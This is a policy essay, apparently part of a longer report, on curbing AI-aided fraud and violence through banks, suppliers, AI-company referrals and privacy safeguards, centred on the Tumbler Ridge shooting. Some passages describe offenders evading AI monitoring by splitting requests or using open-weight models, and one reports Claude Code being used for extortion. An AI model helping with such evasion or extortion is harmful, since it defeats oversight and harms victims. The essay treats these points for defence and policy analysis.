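A similar effort followed in 2011, when Visa tightened its rules and brand owners began reporting the accounts that sellers of fake goods used to take card payments. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) tracked 40 sales programmes over two years and recorded what happened after a seller stopped using an account.

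| Next test purchase | Medicines, no complaint (141 accounts) | Medicines, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| Failed | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints seem to have forced many sellers to change banks. This was expensive, because the old bank could keep money held to cover refunds, in many cases more than $1 million. But medicine sellers who received a complaint were no more likely to stop taking payments than those who didn't. Software sellers did worse, probably because the campaign against them covered every seller and pursued each one to its next bank. Soon a participant in an underground forum wrote that all the software programmes had closed. The numbers are small and the brand owners chose whom to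 report, so the comparison is rough. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* describes illicit payment processors that have since become better at avoiding investigators.

An online shop is also an easier target than a scam because it needs a business account that can take card payments for months, while a scammer may need a stranger's personal account only for an afternoon.

### Mule accounts and payment delays

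Money laundering means disguising where criminal money came from. Fraudsters often start by having victims pay into a mule account, whose owner has lent it, sold it or been tricked into moving the money. Banks have to check new customers' identities, and in 2019 the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, extended its detailed rules to crypto exchanges. Identity checks make it harder to open an account in an invented name, if the bank can spot a forged document or an AI-generated face. But the bank can't tell from these checks whether a real customer plans to hand the account to a criminal.

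Banks can find more mule accounts if they share information. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) describes a trial in which police gave some banks the details of accounts linked to scams. For every account on the list, the banks found and disrupted at least one more that nobody had reported.

Cryptocurrency attracts criminals because nobody can reverse a payment. But many cryptocurrencies record every transfer publicly, so investigators can sometimes trace the money. After Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, paid a ransom of 75 bitcoins in 2021, the FBI recovered about 64 of them. Within days, Binance and its partners froze or intercepted almost half of the money from October's theft. In Singapore, cryptocurrency accounted for only 16% of scam losses in the first half of 2026, and cryptocurrency losses were 43% lower than a year earlier.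 The police think their new cryptocurrency tracing team and public education may have helped.

A bank can also delay a payment. Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to hold a transfer for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. This gives the bank time to ask questions and the customer time to talk to a friend who may recognise the scam. But if the payment is legitimate, the customer may miss a deadline for rent or a house purchase. Nobody seems to have measured how much fraud the delays alone prevent, because banks introduced them alongside other controls.

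### Making banks repay victims

The UK has gone further than most countries in making banks pay for scams. Since October 2024, banks and other payment companies have had to repay most people who were tricked into making a domestic transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. This gives both banks a reason to stop the transfer, although repayment takes nothing from the fraudster. The incentive changed most for receiving banks, which previously had little to lose if their customers were money mules.

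Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the UK's payments regulator commissioned, found that losses to these scams were about 21%, or £73 million a year, lower in the rule's first year than in 2023. Frontier estimated the industry's extra costs at £44 million to £56 million a year, so the rule appears to have been worth its cost. Victims also recovered 65% of what they lost, up from 54%. For claims that qualify under the rule, the share was 89% in early 2026, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026).

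The rule's share of the fall is harder to estimate, because the rule applied to every bank at once and left no comparison group. Frontier's best evidence is that the banks with the highest rates of incoming fraud improved the most. The top five cut their rates by between 52% and 94%, while the largest cut among the five with the lowest rates was 23%. But unusually high rates tend to fall anyway, so some of this pattern would probably have appeared without the rule.

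UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, disputes this finding and reports that by its own count, losses to this kind of fraud rose 19% in 2025. It counts losses when a bank closes the claim, while Frontier counts them when the victim pays. Victims of investment scams can take more than a year to realise what has happened, so many of the losses in UK Finance's figures date from before the rule. Because of the same delay, Frontier's figures can't yet show whether investment scams have fallen.

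Some fraud may have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Losses from scam payments sent abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If displacement caused all of that £39 million increase, it would offset just over half of the £73 million fall. Scam payments to crypto exchanges rose even more, from about £59 million to £153 million. But they had been growing since well before the rule began, and Frontier's main total already includes many of them.

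Guaranteed repayment could also make people careless. Frontier found no sign of this, and banks rejected only about 3% of claims by value because the customer had not been cautious enough. However, just 24% of people in a January 2025 survey knew the rule existed, so carelessness could still increase as more people learn about it.

### Victims who insist on paying

Victims made the transfers themselves in 80.8% of the scams reported in Singapore in the first half of 2026. Better passwords can't prevent this, and some people keep paying even after their bank and family have warned them. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025) describes a new power for such cases. Since July 2025, the police have been able to order banks to restrict the accounts and credit of anyone they reasonably believe is about to send money to a scammer. Abdul Aziz (2025) reports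 that the ministry intends these orders only as a last resort.

The police have rarely used the power. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026) counts 12 orders by mid-February 2026. Ten of the 12 people asked to withdraw money for daily expenses, and the police approved their requests. The police lifted one order because the person no longer seemed at risk, and two others ended after five extensions, the most the law allows. The ministry didn't report whether those two people went on to pay the scammers.

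Singapore's scam losses fell 17.9%, or about S$90 million, to S$410.6 million in the first half of 2026, but a dozen orders can't explain much of that fall. The government had also ordered technology companies to act against impersonation, limited the number of SIM cards per person and introduced caning for scammers. Losses to business email compromise nearly tripled over the same period, to S$57.3 million. The police also report that some victims are handing cash, gold and luxury watches to couriers, which avoids the banks.

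Scammers first contacted 89% of Singapore's victims through online platforms, so banks often become involved only after the victim believes the story. UK Finance complains that British banks bear the cost of repayment while technology and telephone companies do too little. To address this problem, Australia's Scams Prevention Framework will require banks, telephone companies and digital platforms to prevent, detect, disrupt and report scams (*Scams Prevention Framework*, from the country's financial regulator, ASIC).

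Most of these duties begin on March 31, 2027, so there are no results yet. The Australian Financial Complaints Authority will hear disputes against companies in all three industries. Baker McKenzie's *Australia scams prevention draft code and rules released* (2026) describes a further proposal to compensate victims automatically for losses under A$3,000. This could spare people a long dispute over a small sum, but someone would have to decide how the companies share the cost.

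### Refusing to pay ransoms

Ransomware locks an organisation's files until it pays the attacker, who may also threaten to publish stolen data. Paying may save the organisation's business, but it also funds further attacks. Some governments therefore restrict payments. American sanctions forbid paying certain groups, and North Carolina and Florida bar their public agencies from paying any ransom. In July 2025 the UK government announced plans for a similar ban covering public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. Since May 2025, Australia has required larger businesses to report any ransom payment within 72 hours of making it.

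Ransom payments have fallen, but probably not because of these bans, which cover few victims. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that payments dropped from $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024. Police had disrupted some of the largest ransomware groups, and more victims had refused to pay.

A ban on ransom payments works only if attackers believe that victims will obey it. A hospital that can't restore its patients' records may pay secretly, and attackers may turn to private companies that can still pay legally. Good backups help with both problems because they let a victim refuse to pay without losing its files. Neither a ban nor backups will deter an attacker who wants to cause damage rather than make money.

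### How much of the money does AI-aided fraud take?

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts total reported losses from online crime at $20.9 billion. AI-related complaints accounted for $893 million, or about 4%, of those losses. The average loss in those complaints was about $40,000, nearly twice the average of $20,699 for all complaints.

This doesn't mean AI makes a scam twice as profitable. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, and victims of these scams lose large sums with or without AI. Payment controls, like phishing filters, work whether or not AI was involved.

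### Why accomplices are a risk

A mule account usually belongs to a real person, who may talk, make a mistake or already be under investigation. If each participant has a 5% chance of exposing a plan, the chance of exposure is 5% for someone working alone and about 40% for a group of ten. The same arithmetic applies to a person who asks a monitored chatbot ten dangerous questions.

Here too, the members' chances of being exposed may not be independent. If all ten use the same insecure messaging service, one police operation may expose them together. In the extreme case where either everyone is exposed or nobody is, a group of ten is no more likely to be exposed than one person.

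Recruitment can make the true risk higher than 40%, because some people refuse. If one person in four agrees to help, an offender has to approach about 36 people to find nine accomplices, and the 27 who refuse also know something about the plan. Accomplices also have a reason to cooperate with the police after an arrest, since prosecutors may offer a lighter sentence in return for evidence.

Working alone doesn't guarantee secrecy. Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014) studied 119 terrorists who had acted alone or nearly alone, and found that about 64% had told family or friends what they intended to do.

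### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, had far more money and staff than most terrorists. By 1995 it had roughly 10,000 followers in Japan and more in Russia, and some estimates put its assets as high as $1 billion. It raised money from donations and from businesses including computer shops and restaurants, and it made purchases through front companies. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, recruited doctors and science graduates and divided the organisation into "ministries". The group killed eight people with nerve gas in Matsumoto in June 1994, and 14 on the Tokyo subway on March 20, 1995, counting people who died years later.

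Aum Shinrikyo also failed repeatedly, and its attempts at biological attacks caused no known casualties. Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They found that the group's strict hierarchy made weapons programmes easy to start and fund, but hard to run well or judge honestly. Asahara, the group's leader, gave sensitive work to a small circle of trusted followers, which protected the secret but limited the expertise available. A group that fears exposure may therefore be unable to use the help of most of its members.

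The authorities missed several warnings. In November 1989, Aum members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented followers' families, along with his wife and baby son. Sakamoto's colleagues suspected Aum from the start, and someone had left one of the group's badges in the family's flat. A few months later, one of the killers anonymously told the police where to find the child's body, but they searched and found nothing. After the Matsumoto attack, police suspected a local man whose wife was badly injured in it. That summer, people living near Aum's compound complained about fumes, and by November police had found nerve agent residue in the soil there. The police planned a major raid for March 22, 1995, two days after the subway attack.

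Aum's accomplices did expose it, as the arithmetic predicts, but more than five years passed between Sakamoto's murder and the raids. Police were reluctant to investigate a registered religion, and separate regional forces were slow to combine their evidence. If nobody acts on the warning, a 40% chance that a plot is exposed gives much less than a 40% chance that it is stopped.

### Can AI do the accomplices' work?

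Anthropic concluded in August 2025 that one person using AI could do work that might previously have taken a whole team. It reported that one criminal had used its Claude Code tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, some of them above $500,000. Claude helped break into networks, decide which data to steal and write the demands.

Fraud is changing in a similar way. Large scam operations in Southeast Asia employ thousands of people, many of them trafficking victims, to exchange messages with targets. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) tested whether AI could replace these workers. In a small experiment, participants chatted for a week with a person and with an AI system without knowing which was which. 46% complied with a harmless request from the AI, compared with 18% for the human. The experiment involved no money, so it doesn't measure how many people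 the AI could have defrauded, but it suggests that AI can hold the long, friendly conversations that once occupied most of the staff.

Offenders can also use AI to impersonate several people at once. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with AI-generated fakes of the finance chief and other colleagues. The employee then sent about HK$200 million (roughly $25 million) in 15 transfers to five bank accounts. The fraudsters could stage the call without actors, but they still needed bank accounts to receive the money.

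AI seems to have replaced people least in collecting the money. Singapore's police investigated more than 2,900 suspected money mules and scammers in the first half of 2026 and charged at least 470. An AI system can't walk into a shop to cash out gift cards or collect gold from a pensioner's home. It might help someone open an account with a false identity, which is one reason for banks to keep strengthening their identity checks. Criminals can also rent accounts or laundering services from strangers, but those strangers are accomplices whom the police can arrest.

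If AI allowed three people to do the work of ten, the chance of exposure in the earlier example would fall from 40% to about 14%. The drop would be smaller if the three who remained were the mules and couriers, who probably each face more than a 5% risk because they deal with banks, cameras and victims.

The company that runs a hosted AI system can also become a witness, since it may keep a record of the conversations and can notice suspicious requests while the plan is under way. An offender who runs an open-weight model avoids this, and the only record may be on a computer that police don't see until after an arrest.

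## Can dangerous actions be recognised when each looks harmless alone?

Most of the traces an offender leaves are ambiguous. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how poisons affect the body, orders laboratory glassware and pays rent on a storage unit. The AI company sees a question that medical students ask, the supplier sees an ordinary order, and the bank sees a rent payment. Someone who saw all three might want to know more, but each of them sees only one. The same problem arises within one AI company when a person spreads a task over several requests. OpenAI acknowledges in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that some risks become clear only from a pattern across conversations.

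### Why most alerts are false alarms

Suppose ten events in a million are dangerous, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag nine dangerous events and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one alert in 1,100 is genuine. If a reviewer spends 20 minutes on each alert, checking them all takes about 3,300 hours, or roughly a year's work for two people.

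Suppose a second detector of the same quality examines different evidence, and reviewers check only the events that both detectors flag. If the two are independent, about eight dangerous events and 100 harmless ones remain, and checking them takes 36 hours, but the reviewers miss about two dangerous events instead of one.

| What triggers a review | Dangerous events flagged, out of 10 | Harmless events flagged | Genuine alerts |
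| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One signal | 9 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Either of two independent signals | 9.9 | 19,900 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Both of two independent signals | 8 | 100 | 1 in 13 |
| Both of two related signals | 8 to 9 | 2,000 | about 1 in 240 |

The last row is more realistic, because one innocent fact often explains both signals. A chemistry teacher, for example, may ask chatbots about reactions and also buy chemicals. If one in five of the harmless people who trigger the first signal also trigger the second, there are 2,000 false alarms instead of 100. The number of genuine alerts hardly changes, because if each detector catches nine of the ten dangerous events, at least eight of those events must trigger both.

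Another warning sign is most useful when the innocent explanation for the earlier ones doesn't cover it. If someone asks questions about chemistry and then buys chemicals, teaching chemistry could explain both, but it doesn't explain giving the supplier a false name.

Signals are also related if one leads to the other. If an AI company bans a user and warns a competitor, which then bans the same person, the second ban only reflects the first company's suspicion, but the police might think that the two companies had become suspicious independently.

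Combined records also have to belong to the same person, which can be hard to confirm because a bank knows its customer's legal name, while an AI company may know only an email address. Joining two strangers' records by mistake can cause a false alarm, and the benefit of having two signals is lost if one person's records aren't matched.

### Reports from banks

Banking has the largest system for pooling reports of suspicious activity. US banks must report suspicious transactions to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau, which lets police and other agencies search them. FinCEN received about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 financial year.

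Few figures show what happens after banks report suspicious activity. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 of them for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017 their systems produced about 16 million alerts, from which staff filed more than 640,000 reports. At the median bank, 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. If that share held for all the reports, about one alert in 600 led to an inquiry. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2017 that European authorities investigated about 10% of reports further.

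The 4% figure probably understates the reports' value, because the banks wanted lighter duties and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank that filed it. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed six federal law enforcement agencies and estimated that 72% of their investigators had used banks' reports between 2015 and 2018. The reports seem more useful as records to search later than as immediate warnings. A report on a small transfer may mean nothing until police investigate the recipient two years later. This helps against fraud and money laundering, but much less against a planned attack, which police need to hear about beforehand.

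Banks also have a reason to report too much. In 2024 TD Bank agreed to pay American authorities about $3 billion over failures in its controls against money laundering. A bank that files a needless report rarely faces consequences. A law that fined AI companies only for failing to give warnings would create the same incentive.

American law provides two other ways to combine what banks know. FinCEN can send banks the names of suspects on behalf of investigators and require the banks to search their records for matches. These searches start from a known suspect, so they produce far fewer false alarms than a search through everyone's transactions. Banks can also share suspicions about money laundering or terrorism with one another, and the law protects them from lawsuits over this sharing if they meet certain conditions.

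### Reports from chemical and DNA suppliers

There seem to be no EU-wide figures on how often police follow up sellers' reports of suspicious purchases of explosives precursors. American sellers mostly report voluntarily, and a Texas case shows how valuable this can be. In February 2011 a chemical supplier told the FBI about an order from Khalid Aldawsari, a student in Lubbock. He had asked the supplier to send the goods to a freight company, which also became suspicious and called the local police. Investigators then got court approval to monitor him and search his flat, where they found bomb-making materials and a journal describing his plans. A jury convicted him in 2012, and a judge sentenced him to life in prison.

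Aldawsari had already bought other ingredients without anyone reporting him. The two companies were suspicious of the same order for different reasons, one because the buyer seemed odd and the other because the delivery did. Without having to prove anything, the companies gave investigators a reason to look, and the investigators gathered the rest of the evidence under court supervision.

DNA suppliers publish few figures. There seems to be no public count of the flagged orders that American suppliers have reported to the FBI, or of what came of them. The reporting and record-keeping that NSTM-6 requires should at least let someone count the reports and compare orders placed with different companies. Three orders that each look only slightly odd to a different supplier could look much odder to an official who knew about all of them.

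### What AI companies tell others

AI companies already report apparent child sexual abuse material in large numbers. American law requires online companies to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that passes reports to the police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports from January to June 2026, or about 700 a day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) quotes the company as saying it made over 200 law enforcement referrals from July to September, or at least two a day.

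The difference comes partly from what reviewers have to decide. Possessing an abuse image is usually a crime in itself, and software can compare a file with a database of known images, but there is no equivalent database for intent to kill. Someone who describes a shooting may be a novelist, a frightened pupil or a future attacker, and a reviewer has to predict which.

Companies also warn one another. OpenAI (2025) lists two industry groups among its partners, the Frontier Model Forum and the Tech Coalition. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, had agreed to share information about threats, worrying capabilities and weaknesses in their models. This should help them fix a shared gap in their safeguards at about the same time. The Forum publishes too little to show how often members share information or whether doing so has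 prevented any harm.

The Tech Coalition's Lantern programme comes closer to sharing information about people. Members exchange signals such as usernames and web links connected with child abuse, and each company then checks its own service. During a trial, the file storage company Mega shared links that led Meta to remove more than 10,000 Facebook and Instagram profiles, pages and accounts. Meta investigated before removing them rather than acting on Mega's suspicion alone.

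A similar programme for violent threats could stop people from moving to another chatbot after a ban, but one company's mistake could then shut someone out of every major AI service. Requiring each company to find its own evidence before acting, instead of relying on another's judgment, would reduce that risk. AI companies seem to lack the clear legal protection that American banks have when they discuss a suspicious customer.

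### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, shot and killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed a teacher's aide and five pupils at the local secondary school before killing herself, according to CP24 (2026). OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier and had not told the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. In June 2025 an automated system detected the account and passed it to human reviewers. They closed the account for violating OpenAI's rules but did not alert law enforcement, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning", which was OpenAI's threshold for a referral.

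OpenAI has said little publicly about the conversations. The Associated Press's *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that the company had identified the account for "furtherance of violent activities". The *Wall Street Journal* reported that some posts described scenarios of gun violence and alarmed staff. The law firm Edelson, a critic of OpenAI, says in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. Edelson also cites OpenAI's explanation that frequent referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced.

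After the ban, she used a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had named her. OpenAI had a system for recognising people who returned after a ban, but it didn't connect her two accounts, so the first failure to link records happened within a single company.

Other companies had records too. After the attack, it emerged that she had made a Roblox game that simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall. Someone who knew about both the game and the conversations would have had more reason to worry than someone who knew about only one. But the two signals are difficult to combine, because an interest in violent fiction could explain both.

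Nobody can tell from the public evidence whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. The police would have had months to act, but they might have had no crime to investigate. OpenAI's threshold is also hard to judge without knowing how many similar accounts it reviewed that summer and didn't report. Telling the police about all of them would have been easy if there were five, but much harder to defend if there were 50,000.

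### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria for referrals and would have referred the account under the new ones. The company now accepts that a person may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. It also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

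OpenAI had begun changing the criteria several months before the letter, and so apparently before the shooting. A company that loosens its threshold could also apply the new standard to its most serious recent bans. Reviewing those would take far less work than searching every user's conversations again.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised for not alerting the police. DW reports that David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". In September the province sued OpenAI in California over the failure, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The suit also alleges that OpenAI never delivered the reforms it promised, which no court has yet tested.

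The more than 200 referrals show that OpenAI now contacts the police regularly. However, Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison. OpenAI also didn't report how many referrals led the police to a real threat, so the number could reflect good detection, excessive caution or both.

OpenAI announced further restrictions on October 30. ChatGPT will give fewer details about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking, and will answer more cautiously if recent conversations contain warning signs. OpenAI is also working to apply the stricter limits on weapons information to anyone it predicts is under 18, even without signs of violent intent. With these measures, OpenAI doesn't have to guess what a particular person intends, but historians and worried parents will also get less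 complete answers.

### Should the law require reports?

Canadian law had not changed by early December 2026. Eby wants a national minimum standard because he doesn't trust AI companies to set their own thresholds. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, warned in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026) that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable". The two positions are compatible because a minimum standard could cover only serious threats.

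In June the federal government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. According to the Government of Canada (2026), chatbot companies would have to be transparent about when they report users who intend to harm themselves or others. This would not require them to report anyone. A company could apparently comply by publishing a very high threshold for reporting, although it would then have to defend that threshold in public.

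DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes a stronger rule for emergencies. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available immediately. This could help someone who is frightened by their own thoughts, without requiring the company to identify anyone to the police. But the rule depends on an expressed intention, so it might not have applied to the Tumbler Ridge attacker if she only described fictional scenarios.

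Regulators could fine a company up to C$10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and courts could impose higher fines for the most serious offences. The House of Commons heritage committee was still studying the bill on December 5, and MediaPolicy.ca, in *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), expected the committee to turn to amendments in the new year. British Columbia's attorney general has separately asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge* (2026).

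The EU's Digital Services Act already imposes a broader duty. A company that hosts users' content must promptly tell the authorities if it learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is less clear how far this duty covers private conversations with a chatbot, since the law was written mainly for services where people store or publish material.

In the Tarasoff case of 1976, California's Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who knows a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. The therapist had alerted the campus police, who questioned the patient and let him go. Nobody warned the woman the patient had talked about, and he later killed her. A rule that requires only a call to the police can leave the potential victim unprotected. An AI company is less able to protect a potential victim than a therapist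 is, because its reviewers have never met the user and may not know who the victim would be.

### Privacy and wrongful suspicion

People tell chatbots things they wouldn't post in public. The Logic notes that earlier versions of Canada's online harms bill dealt mainly with social media, and that including AI would cover much more intimate material. In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, the legal scholar Michael Geist (2026) objected to using such a law to make companies report private chats. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy at McGill University took the other side in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, arguing that Tumbler Ridge showed why companies shouldn't make these safety decisions alone.

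A duty to report what reviewers happen to find intrudes less than a duty to search everyone's conversations. American law requires companies to report child abuse material they discover, but not to search for it. One reason is that a company that searches on the government's orders may count as the government's agent, and a court might then throw out evidence obtained without a warrant. Canada's constitution also protects people against unreasonable searches, and Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists this protection among the rights that the bill could affect.

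Monitoring can also discourage lawful research. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance in June 2013, visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism fell by a fifth or more, according to the legal scholar Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016). Other news may explain part of the fall, but the drop suggests that some people avoid a subject if they think the authorities are watching. A toxicologist or a journalist who covers extremism can't avoid their subject, and may switch to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. The police would then learn less about the people, innocent or not, who are most likely to trigger an alert.

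False alarms can seriously harm the people who are flagged. The *New York Times* reported in 2022 that a father in San Francisco had photographed his young son's swollen genitals at a nurse's request, so that a doctor could see them. Google's software flagged the pictures, and a human reviewer who didn't know about the medical request agreed. Google closed the father's account and reported him. The police cleared him, but Google still refused to restore the account.

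A police referral needs stronger evidence than a ban because an appeal, which OpenAI allows, can correct a mistaken ban but can't undo a visit from armed officers. Between a ban and a referral, a company could offer help, restrict certain answers or ask a specialist to reread the conversation.

False reports can overload the police. If a company with 500 million users wrongly reported one in 100,000 of them, police would receive reports on 5,000 innocent people. In a 2024 study of the reporting system run by the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, Stanford researchers found that officers received more reports than they could investigate and often couldn't tell which were urgent, partly because companies left out useful details. A report that describes what alarmed the reviewer and which innocent explanations they considered may be more useful than ten that contain only a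 username and a label.

### Combining records without sharing everything

Two companies can find the customers who worry them both without merging their databases. They can use private set intersection, a method that reveals which names appear on both lists and hides the rest. Suppose a bank and an AI company each have a short list of customers who seriously concern them. They first turn each customer's email address into a number, *x*, using the same public rule.

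The bank raises its numbers to a secret power, *a*, and the AI company raises its own to a different secret power, *b*. Both use a kind of arithmetic that makes this step very hard to reverse. They then exchange the results, and each raises the other's numbers to its own secret power. Anyone on both lists gives the same final value from each list, because (*x*^*a*)^*b* = (*x*^*b*)^*a*. The other customers' numbers look random. SecureDNA's encrypted screening of DNA orders uses related techniques.

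This protects customers who appear on only one list, but it doesn't make either list more accurate. If both companies mistakenly list chemistry teachers, any teacher on both lists will still be matched. A dishonest participant could also add names to find out whether the other company suspects those people, so someone has to control who may join and which names they may submit. The method also fails if a customer gave the two companies different email addresses.

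A match should lead to a closer look before anyone discloses a conversation, and a warrant lets a judge decide whether the evidence justifies disclosure. From July to December 2025, OpenAI received 75 government requests for the content of users' accounts and disclosed data for 62. It also received ten emergency requests and disclosed data for one. Requests for content rose to 146 in the first half of 2026. Emergencies need a faster route, but a judge or regulator can still review the decision afterwards.

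Limits on how long companies keep data protect people from data theft and later misuse, but they also make slow patterns harder to spot. If OpenAI had deleted everything about its June 2025 ban after 30 days, it could not have recognised the second account or helped the police after the shooting. A reasonable compromise is to delete ordinary conversations quickly and keep a small, well-protected record of serious violations for longer, with a fixed deletion date and a way for people to challenge it.

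These safeguards are worth little unless outsiders can check how a company applies them. Auditors could examine random samples of both the cases reviewers referred and those they dismissed, to estimate how many innocent people the threshold catches and how many dangerous people it misses. Bill C-34 would require companies to publish safety plans with figures on flagged content, and would let its new regulator give approved researchers access to data. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI plans to publish its own Community Safety Report in 2027.

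British Columbia's chief coroner has ordered an inquest into the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting. It will examine the role of AI, the source of the weapons and the availability of mental health care, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). The province's privacy commissioner also ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the shooting. OpenAI is challenging that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

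## Should controls fall on the AI or on the later steps?

In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed the open letter asking Congress to make DNA suppliers screen their orders. WinBuzzer's *AI Leaders From Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft Back DNA Screening* also quotes David Relman, a microbiologist and biosecurity expert at Stanford University, who thinks society needs other points of control because screening may sometimes fail. "That's where the AI companies are going to have to step up," he said.

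Most people in this debate want both upstream and downstream controls, but they disagree about which to rely on more. A single upstream control can reduce many kinds of misuse, but it also restricts honest users. Downstream controls are usually better targeted, but they depend on thousands of suppliers, banks and employers.

### Defences outside the model

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that governments should invest mainly in resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They warn against "extraordinary" interventions. In their view, a measure is more extraordinary if it restricts people before there is clear evidence of harm, burdens a tool's makers instead of the people who misuse it, or relies on emergency powers instead of ordinary lawmaking.

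Their main practical argument is that restrictions on AI have to become harsher over time to keep working. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, and limiting their spread has still taken decades of diplomacy, inspections and sometimes military force. AI has no equivalent bottleneck. Advanced chips are scarce, but this limits who can train the best model more than who can run a copy of an older one. To keep a dangerous capability away from everyone, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then license new releases, and perhaps control what researchers publish. A cheaper way to train models could still make all these rules ineffective, and a society that had built no other defences would then be unprotected.

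Kapoor and Narayanan also give examples of governments overreaching. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations lifted those restrictions. Encryption now protects online banking, so keeping the restrictions would have weakened one of the main defences against fraud.

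For cybersecurity, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that free programs have for years been better than people at finding certain software flaws. These programs helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. However, a skilled person still had to turn each flaw into an attack, whereas AI models can now link the stages of an attack by themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that earlier changes of this kind did a lot of damage at first, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended.

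They also concede that resilience requires many agencies and companies to work together, which the US government is not good at organising. This is the biggest weakness in their case, because resilience measures protect people only if someone builds them.

### Using the lead to prepare

Helen Toner reaches a similar conclusion in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* by looking at costs. Each new best model costs more to train than the last, but the cost of matching a given level of ability falls quickly. Policymakers can track the most advanced models by following the few companies with enormous computing clusters, but to stop novices from making a known virus, they would have to keep a fixed level of ability out of reach while it gets cheaper every year.

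Toner therefore treats the gap between the best models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which society knows what offenders will soon be able to do and can prepare. Governments could use the time to strengthen DNA screening, stockpile protective equipment and help power companies improve their security. Toner supports lengthening the buffer by keeping the most advanced models private for a while, and by testing models early so that the warning comes sooner.

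The delay has some value even if nobody uses the time to prepare. Righetti estimates that AI assistance adds about 0.85 percentage points to the yearly chance of a deliberately caused epidemic. If that is right, keeping the capability private for six months would avoid about 0.4 points.

A case from December 2026 is close to what Toner has in mind. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and withheld their methods. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency then urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptographic standards. Defenders now have a head start, but two companies found weaknesses separately, so others may soon do the same.

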